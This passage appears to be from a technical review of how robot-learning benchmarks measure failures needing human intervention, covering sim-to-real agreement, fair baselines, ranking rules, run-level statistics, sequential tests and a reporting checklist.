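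Twenty trials is a small sample, but the difference is large. *DuoBench* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reports its real trials with Wilson intervals, which estimate the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample. For zero successes in 15 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 20%. By the same calculation, a robot with no failures in 15 attempts might still fail one time in five. The method gives intervals of about 53% to 89% for Balaji and colleagues' unfiltered policies and 5% to 36% for their filtered ones. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

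A real bottle has no health value to read, so Balaji and colleagues judged each trial by observable damage, such as a toppled fragile object or water on the laptop. An observer can't see a hairline crack or a strained joint. They also counted "unsafe contact", which is partly a matter of opinion, and they don't report whether the observer knew which policy was running. The paper pools results from the two tasks, so readers can't tell whether both improved. An unsafe rate of 75% could mean 10 of 10 trials were unsafe in one task and five of 10 in the other.

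The trial is good evidence that filtering demonstrations by simulated damage can make a real arm safer. It doesn't show that the health values are accurate, because a simple rule against toppling bottles or wetting laptops might have removed many of the same demonstrations.

### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

FARL and the filtered policies reduced failures both in simulation and on real arms. A simulator could correctly predict that failures will decrease and still be badly wrong about how often they occur. Checking simulated failure rates against real ones requires running the same policies in matched real and simulated scenes, which Li and colleagues did not do. Their simulated and real trials used different arms, different training lengths and separately trained policies.

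Several recent studies have made matched comparisons, mostly for task success. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual measures. Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for the rankings. Mean maximum rank violation weights ranking mistakes by their size:

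$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;\mathbb{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big],$$

where $R_i$ and $S_i$ are the real and simulated success rates of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 50% and 52% costs little, while swapping policies at 50% and 80% costs a lot.

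All three measures can be perfect even when the simulated failure rates are far from the real ones. Suppose three robots fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of simulated episodes and in 10%, 20% and 40% of real ones. Both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0, but the robots fail five times as often in reality as in simulation. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates, which is about 19 percentage points in this example.

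Hickok found a similar pattern when he ran five policies, none trained on real data from his set-up, on a low-cost arm and a simulated copy of it. The policies ranked in the same order on both, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance, but simulated success was 9 to 31 percentage points higher than real success. Among paired episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. A researcher could rely on the simulation to choose between these policies, but someone using it to plan staffing would expect too few failures.

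*PolaRiS* (2025) also found strong agreement between simulated and real policy rankings across six paired environments, with 20 real rollouts per policy in each. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, achieved a Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018 over five types of policy, according to Hickok. He also cites a retest of SIMPLER, an earlier simulator, in which other researchers ran new rollouts and found only weak agreement between simulated and real rankings. Agreement in one laboratory therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in another. *RoboDojo* (2026) found that several policies ranked differently in simulation and reality, and its real trials exposed jerky movements and unsafe behaviour that success rates didn't capture.

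*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what the cameras would see. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials. GPT-4o judged the generated videos, although its balanced accuracy on RoboArena's real recordings in FailBench was only 0.73. These findings are compatible because the measured rate in the formula $m=dp+f(1-p)$ is a linear function of the true rate. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes for every policy can therefore preserve the correlation, but its individual verdicts and the measured failure rate can still be wrong.

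The evidence is much weaker for safety violations. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same written safety rules to simulated household tasks and to a real Franka arm in approximately matched scenes. Over 12 matched conditions with 30 rollouts each, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. The correlation for safe success was probably high because a robot has to complete the task to achieve it, so it depends heavily on task success.

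With only 12 conditions, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. A violation rate of 20% also has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so sampling error would hide small differences between conditions. The result gives no support for using simulated violations to predict real rates, but it doesn't prove that they are useless as predictors.

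Part of the difficulty may be that a robot has to touch something before it can do harm. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, fine-tuning raised the share of rollouts in which one policy engaged with the objects from 41% to 84%, while the share of those rollouts with violations fell from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate barely changed, from about 22% to 18%, because the policy engaged more often but was less likely to commit a violation when it did. If a policy hesitates in simulation and acts readily on the real arm, or the reverse, its simulated violation rate will be wrong even if the simulator models every contact correctly. Reporting engagement separately would help identify this problem.

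Simulators don't model every contact correctly, either. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a task in which a robot must place a can beside a pot. Some policies shoved the objects instead, and the simulated impact moved the pot unrealistically far, which satisfied the success rule. On a real arm, the same shove moved the pot much less and often failed. In Bounded Push, a similarly exaggerated impact would create a false failure by sending a puck over the boundary when a real one would have stayed on the table. Kim and colleagues point out that a policy can also keep its accuracy on real hardware while exceeding force limits or triggering interventions too late. Because the size and even the direction of the error can differ between failure rules, each rule needs its own comparison with real trials.

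## Conditions for comparing methods

A lower failure count is evidence of a better method only if both methods were tested under the same conditions. They need the same failure rule, horizon, rule for ending episodes, interaction budget and starting policy. The comparison also depends on what recorded data each method had, whether failure labels were available during training, and how much effort went into tuning its settings. Methods that differ on one of these points can still be compared, but readers need to know about the difference.

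In simulation, Li and colleagues tested the methods under fairly equal conditions, but the preparation for the test was much less equal. In the test, all the methods ran on FailureBench's four tasks and spent a million steps fine-tuning a policy pre-trained on the same demonstrations.

### What each method received

| Method | Task demonstrations | Recovery trajectories | Recorded transitions with failures | Failure labels during online training |
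|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 20 | 120 | 20,000 to 200,000 | not needed |
| Uni-O4 | 20 | none mentioned | none mentioned | not needed |
| PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, CPO | 20, through the starting policy | none mentioned | none mentioned | needed |
| FARL with a planner | 20 | not used to choose actions | 20,000 to 200,000 | not needed |
| FARL with the Recovery RL critic | 20 | 120 | not stated | not stated |

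Uni-O4 apparently learned from the 20 task demonstrations alone, so FARL's 43.6% reduction in failure episodes reflects the combined effect of its algorithm and its extra data. The comparison is fair for a laboratory that already has recordings of failures and wants to use them, since Uni-O4 has no component that could learn from them. A laboratory that would have to make the recordings first needs another control, such as Uni-O4 with the 120 recovery trajectories added to its pre-training data.

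The planner variant has a similar problem. It benefits from the recorded failures through FARL's world model, but it has to plan its own recovery actions instead of learning them from demonstrations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery policy draws on expert behaviour that planning would struggle to discover. The planner's higher failure counts could therefore reflect the missing demonstrations as much as any weakness of planning.

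The established safe-learning methods, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO, had more information than FARL in one respect, because they learn from the cost at each online step. FARL's world model and recovery policy stay fixed online and need no new labels. A simulator supplies cost labels for free, but a million of them would be expensive to collect on a real robot, so FARL has a practical advantage that the failure counts don't measure.

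*Recovery RL* came closer to giving the methods equal preparation. Every method with a safety critic received the same offline data and the same pre-trained critic, and all the methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, so the main remaining difference was how each method used the critic's warnings. On a task where an arm has to pull out one block without toppling the others, Recovery RL did much worse without offline pre-training, but only a little worse when its critic and recovery policy stopped learning online. If FARL depends on its recordings to the same degree, much of its lead over Uni-O4 comes from having them.

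On real robots, equal preparation is harder to arrange because methods need different kinds of help. In *UniIntervene++*, the methods shared prior data, rewards and robot time "wherever applicable", but only the new method had a hand-built controller for each task. In a more informative control experiment, the program had all of the new method's controllers but chose between them at random, with fixed probabilities, instead of learning when to use each one. Success fell from 88% to 75% on ring transfer and from 85% to 80% on towel folding, so learning when to use the controllers accounted for only 5 to 13 percentage points of the method's success.

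### Failures before the count begins

Neither of Li and colleagues' failure counts includes the failures in FARL's recordings, and including them could change the result. In Bounded Push, FARL had 951 failure episodes. If its reduction there matched the 43.6% average, Uni-O4 had about 1,686, or 735 more. If each recorded failure took 100 steps, the recordings contain 200 to 2,000 failures. After one training run, FARL's total would therefore range from 535 fewer failures than Uni-O4 to 1,265 more. At the high end, FARL would need three runs using the same recordings before its total fell below Uni-O4's. Reusing the recordings may not always work, because Li and colleagues made them by adding noise to one pre-trained policy, and another policy might fail in other ways.

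On the real arm, an operator took 10 to 20 minutes per task to collect each of the three kinds of demonstration (task, recovery and failure). Uni-O4 needs only the task demonstrations, so FARL took an extra 20 to 40 minutes of operator time per task. Even if Uni-O4 had failed in all 50 training episodes and FARL in none, each repair would have to take more than 24 seconds for FARL to save any human time. A requested reset on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm took 8.8 seconds, and at that rate 50 repairs would take only about seven minutes. FARL saves human time only if training lasts much longer than 50 episodes, if repairs are slow or if several runs share the demonstrations.

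Harm matters as well as time. A deliberate failure usually does less harm than an accident because an operator can push slowly, use a plastic cup instead of a glass and stand ready to stop the arm. *Recovery RL* makes this argument for collecting violations under human supervision, and its supplement lists how many violating states each offline dataset contains. Far less data may be enough, since the method still performed well on the block task with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000. A similar test of FARL would show how many of its recorded failures were necessary.

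### Tuning and stopping rules

Every learning method has settings to choose, such as how much predicted risk triggers a recovery. Li and colleagues say that the established safe-learning methods did poorly "despite careful hyperparameter tuning", but they don't report how many settings they tried, which score they used to choose among them, or what cost limit they set for these methods. A cost limit close to zero can make a robot so cautious that it hardly moves, which might explain P3O's return of 95 in Bounded Push.

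*Recovery RL* tuned every method for the score it later reported. It first chose the risk discount and risk threshold that worked best for its own method, then used the same values for the other methods and tuned only their penalty weights. This kept the safety critic identical across methods, but it probably favoured the paper's own method slightly, because another method might have done better with a different threshold.

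Unequal tuning can make equally good methods appear different. If a researcher trains once with each of 20 equally good settings, luck alone will make the best run, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. A competing method trained once with its default settings does not have this advantage. Retraining with the chosen setting and new seeds removes the advantage from the reported score, but the failures during tuning still happened. On a real robot, trying 20 settings could cause many more failures than the final run.

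The rule for ending episodes can also determine a score almost by itself. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports a cost of exactly 25.00 for some methods. The cost limit was 25, and a rule stopped each episode once the cost went over the permitted range. The score is therefore little guide to how those robots would have behaved if the episode had continued. Eckel and colleagues warn that a robot may learn to end its episodes early, for instance by falling over, because a short episode leaves less time for violations.

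### Restarting from the same failures

Even with equal preparation, two robots in training soon encounter different situations. A robot may have few unrecovered failures because it recovers well or because it rarely needs to recover. Researchers can separate these skills in a simulator by saving the state in which something went wrong and restarting every method from there.

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than FARL, builds a benchmark on this principle. It first runs a single vision-language-action model on ten groups of simulated tasks at five levels of difficulty. It counts an attempt as a failure if it takes more than 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration. These are task failures, and many of them would not need a person's help.

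For each of 629 selected failures, an annotator marked the interval in which the attempt started to go wrong. The researchers set 384 failures aside for testing. In most of the others, a person took over at ten randomly chosen moments within the interval and completed the task, which produced 2,400 accepted recoveries. The researchers then trained several copies of the original model further, using the same number of updates but different data. They tested every copy by restarting it three times from the midpoint of each test interval.

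| Further training | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts | Success from normal starts, stricter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Human recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Recoveries and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |
| Recoveries and failed attempts, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% | 2.3% |

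The recovery column covers the three easier levels, and the other columns cover all five. In the first row, the unchanged model recovered 22% of the time from states where it had already failed, because it had new random draws and more time. Without that row, a reader might credit those recoveries to the new training. The second row rules out the explanation that any additional training would have helped, because training on human recoveries beat further training on the old demonstrations by 29.4 percentage points.

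The groups received the same amount of training but different amounts of human labour. Annotation took 5.4 hours and the takeovers took 14.0 hours, while the group that continued with the original demonstrations received no new human work. Li, Yan and colleagues say they did not test whether spending the same human time on new demonstrations would have helped as much. The result is therefore evidence that these recoveries help more than no new data, but not that they help more than 19 hours of other human work.

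Training on recoveries made the model much worse at the ordinary task, partly because the operator's controls moved the arm more slowly and the model copied that pace. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 came after the shorter time limit. The time limit also affects the comparison between methods. Mixing in demonstrations was 13.5 points better than recoveries alone under the longer limit, but only 2.3 points better under the shorter one. Li, Yan and colleagues report results under both limits and disclose that they chose the longer one for this test after seeing some of the results.

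Matched restarts measure how well a robot recovers from failures, but not how often it fails. The benchmark takes eight test failures from nearly every combination of task and level, regardless of how common failures are in that combination. One combination produced nine failures in 918 simulated attempts and another produced 17 in 30, but both contribute eight. To predict how often a person would have to help, researchers would need to multiply each combination's failure rate by the share of failures that the robot can't recover from.

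### Ranking methods on two measures

Since a motionless robot has no failures, any ranking has to combine safety with performance. Researchers use several rules, and these can disagree.

The least controversial condition is dominance. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) prints dominated results in grey. Dominance requires no judgement about how many successes a failure is worth, but it often leaves several methods unranked. A motionless robot has no failures, so only another method with zero failures can dominate it. *SB-TRPO* deals with this by highlighting a method's score only if the method earns a positive reward and reaches a "safety probability" of at least 50%.

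A fixed failure limit usually gives a single winner, the best performer among the methods that stay within it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated safety tasks, marks this method in green in its results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual procedure for one collection of recorded data, which sets the limit at an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, depending on the task. Because the limit applies to an average, a method can stay within it despite rare, severe failures. If 57 of 60 test episodes have zero cost and the other three have a cost of 180 each, the average is 9, so the policy counts as safe under a limit of 10.

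Safety Gym, an older collection of navigation tasks, ranks methods first by whether they meet a cost limit and then by dominance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes three measurements: the final policy's return, its cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. Methods whose final policy exceeds the limit on cost per episode rank below all methods that meet it. Among those that meet it, one method ranks above another only if it dominates on return and cost rate after equal amounts of training.

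The scores are averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO, an algorithm that ignores costs, scores 1.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO has by far the highest return of the three methods, but it ranks last because its final policy clearly exceeds the limit. The other two are close enough to the limit to count as meeting it. Neither of them is better on both measures, since TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate.

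Ray and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that, below some level, a further reduction no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for time spent near a hazard, but less convincing for failures that need human intervention, because the tenth broken glass takes as long to sweep up as the first.

*Recovery RL* reduces both measures to one number, the ratio of successes to violations during training:

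$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}.$$

Adding one to both counts prevents division by zero, but it gives a motionless robot a score of 1. A robot with 400 successes and 500 violations scores 0.80, so it ranks below one that does nothing. The ratio also doesn't account for scale. A robot with nine successes and no violations scores 10, while one with 900 successes and 100 violations scores 8.9.

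In the following invented example, four methods each train for 1,000 episodes, and the final policy may fail in at most 5% of episodes. Method C uses a recovery policy during training but not in the final test, so its failure rate rises in that test.

| Method | Successes in training | Failures in training | Final success rate | Final failure rate | Recovery RL's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
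| Motionless | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| A | 300 | 20 | 60% | 3% | 14.3 |
| B | 600 | 100 | 85% | 4% | 6.0 |
| C | 700 | 40 | 90% | 8% | 17.1 |

| Ranking rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dominance on final success and training failures | C beats B; no other pair has a winner |
| Highest final success within the limit | B wins |
| Safety Gym's protocol | C is last; the other three have no order |
| Recovery RL's ratio | C, then A, B and the motionless robot |

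Method B ranks first under the fixed limit but is the only method that the dominance rule eliminates. Method C ranks first on the ratio, but Safety Gym's protocol places it below a robot that does nothing. These rules reflect different priorities. Someone who will keep the recovery policy running may reasonably prefer C, while someone who plans to remove it should care about the 8%. Researchers should choose the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they can often find one that favours their own method.

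FARL's results allow only some of these rankings. FARL had fewer failure episodes than the planner and the Recovery RL critic on every task, and Li and colleagues report that it also had the best final returns, so it dominates both on average results. Dominance can't rank PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO because their failure counts aren't published, and any of them could have had fewer failures than FARL. Safety Gym's protocol can't be applied to any of the methods because Li and colleagues don't report how often the final policies fail.

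### How much three runs can show

Dominance on average results can still be luck. In Obstructed Push, FARL had 1,915 ± 711 failure episodes and the Recovery RL critic 2,175 ± 128. Li and colleagues don't define the ± or give the number of runs behind the failure counts. However, every average in their table ends in .00 or .67, as averages of three whole numbers often do, and they report three seeds for the returns. If each ± is a standard deviation over three runs, the standard error of the difference is

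$$\sqrt{\frac{711^2}{3}+\frac{128^2}{3}}\approx 417.$$

The gap of 260 failure episodes is about 0.6 standard errors. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about four standard errors on either side of that gap, from about 2,000 fewer episodes with FARL to 1,400 more. The same calculation gives very different results for the other tasks.

| Task | Fewer failure episodes with FARL | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
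|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 300 | 172 | 1.7 |
| Bounded Soccer | 808 | 103 | 7.9 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 841 | 41 | 20.5 |
| Obstructed Push | 260 | 417 | 0.6 |

The evidence that FARL's world model gives better warnings is strong in Bounded Soccer and Fragile Push Wall but weak in the other two tasks. If the true gap in Obstructed Push were 260, researchers would need about 60 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

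Even thousands of failures may not be enough to show that two methods differ, because failure counts can vary more between runs than they would if failures were independent. Over three runs of Obstructed Push, FARL had 5,744 failure episodes and the Recovery RL critic had 6,525. If failures occurred independently at a constant rate, each total would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the gap would be seven standard errors. But FARL averaged 1,915 failures per run, and a Poisson count with that mean has a standard deviation of 44, whereas FARL's runs varied by 711.

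Failure counts are overdispersed when they vary more between runs than a Poisson model predicts. Failures within a run come from one policy as it develops, and a policy that learns a harmful action early may repeat it hundreds of times. The failures are therefore not independent, so the run is the unit of evidence. A negative binomial model, which has an additional parameter for the extra variation, is a common choice when there are enough runs to estimate it. The variation also differs between tasks, so a single correction for every task would be wrong. In Fragile Push Wall, failure counts for all three versions of FARL varied less than a Poisson model predicts, and those for the planner version varied far less.

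More test episodes can't make up for too few runs either. Suppose a method's true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a single yes-or-no test has a standard deviation of about 50. With $m$ runs and $n$ test episodes per run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{m}+\frac{50^2}{mn}}.$$

Three runs with 20 test episodes each give a standard error of 8.7 points. Using 200 episodes per run lowers it to 6.1, but with only three runs, no number of episodes can bring it below 5.8. Ten runs with 20 episodes each lower it to 4.7 and need 200 episodes in total instead of 600. *Recovery RL* used ten seeds per method in simulation and three on the real robot, where it showed each run separately instead of only an average.

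### Testing from the same starts

Some starting positions are harder than others, and pairing, which means testing both policies from the same positions, removes this source of noise. Suppose policies A and B each attempt a task from 100 starting positions, and A succeeds 60 times and B 50 times. If the positions were different for each policy, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the positions were the same and the outcomes differed in 14 of them, with A succeeding in 12 and B in two. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time.

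On a real table, researchers can approximately match the conditions for two policies by marking the puck's position and alternating between the policies, so that changes in lighting or wear affect both. In a simulator, the conditions can match exactly. *FailPoint-X* checks that the physical state is identical at every restart and uses the same random seeds for all methods.

Pairing doesn't make related tests independent. Li, Yan and colleagues ran 720 tests per method in their main comparison, but these came from only ten groups of tasks, and the benefit of human recoveries ranged from −1.4 to +73.6 percentage points across groups. They therefore resampled whole groups to calculate uncertainty, which gave a 95% interval of 17 to 45 points for the average benefit. Treating the 720 tests as independent would have given an interval of about 25 to 34 points, much narrower than the evidence justifies.

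They trained each version once, so even the wider interval applies only to those particular models. Another training run with the same recoveries might score higher or lower, by an amount that can't be estimated from the data. The 29-point benefit is large enough that a reversal seems unlikely. With one training run per method, the value-based method's 1.5-point lead over plain copying would be inconclusive even if the test interval had excluded zero.

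Li, Yan and colleagues also decided in advance to count a difference only if its interval excluded zero and it was at least five points. The minimum size is useful because, with enough tests, even a trivial difference becomes statistically detectable.

### Stopping a test early

Repeatedly checking results during an experiment and stopping when one policy is clearly ahead raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test. Researchers may be tempted to do this because trials on real robots are slow. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, a test with a 5% false-positive rate for a single check has an overall rate of about 14%. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant has the same effect.

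Sequential tests allow repeated checks. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running ratio of how well two hypotheses explain the results. For example, a laboratory could use it to test whether a finished policy fails in 10% of episodes or in 30%, with a 5% chance of error either way.

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Each failure multiplies it by $0.3/0.1=3$.
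3. Each episode without a failure multiplies it by $0.7/0.9\approx0.78$.
4. The test stops in favour of 30% when the ratio reaches 19, and in favour of 10% when it falls to 1/19.

The test can stop after three failures in a row, because $3^3=27$, or after 12 episodes in a row without a failure. A test with a fixed number of episodes would need around 40 for similar error rates. To compare two policies, researchers can run both from the same starting conditions and apply a similar test to the pairs of runs with different outcomes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) presents a sequential test for comparing robot policies with few trials. Evaluators set a maximum number of trials in advance and can stop sooner if the evidence is sufficient.

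These tests suit finished policies, whose failure rate stays roughly constant. The rate changes during training, so each complete training run should count as one result. A test that stops early tends to exaggerate the difference between policies, because it is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look larger. Such a test can show which policy fails less often, but a separate set of trials gives a better estimate of how much less.

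Statistics are only part of a useful evaluation. Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend that robotics researchers also describe their experimental conditions, use several measures besides success rate and explain in words how the robot failed. These explanations are particularly useful here because two methods with equal failure counts may require very different cleanup.

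### What to report

For a benchmark of failures that need human intervention, a short list covers most of what readers need to compare two methods:

- the failure rule with its thresholds, and whether a failure ends the episode;
- the horizon, the interaction budget and the denominator of every rate;
- the starting policy, preferably one saved copy shared by all the methods;
- each method's recorded data, the number of failures in it and the hours of human work it took;
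- the source of the failure labels, and whether each method could use them during training;
- the number of settings tried for each method, the score used to choose among them and the failures in those runs;
- final performance, final failure rate and failures during training for every method, with a motionless robot as a reference;
- the ranking rule and any failure limit, with a note of whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results;
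- the result of every training run, the meaning of each ±, the number of test starts, whether the methods shared them and the rule for stopping the tests.
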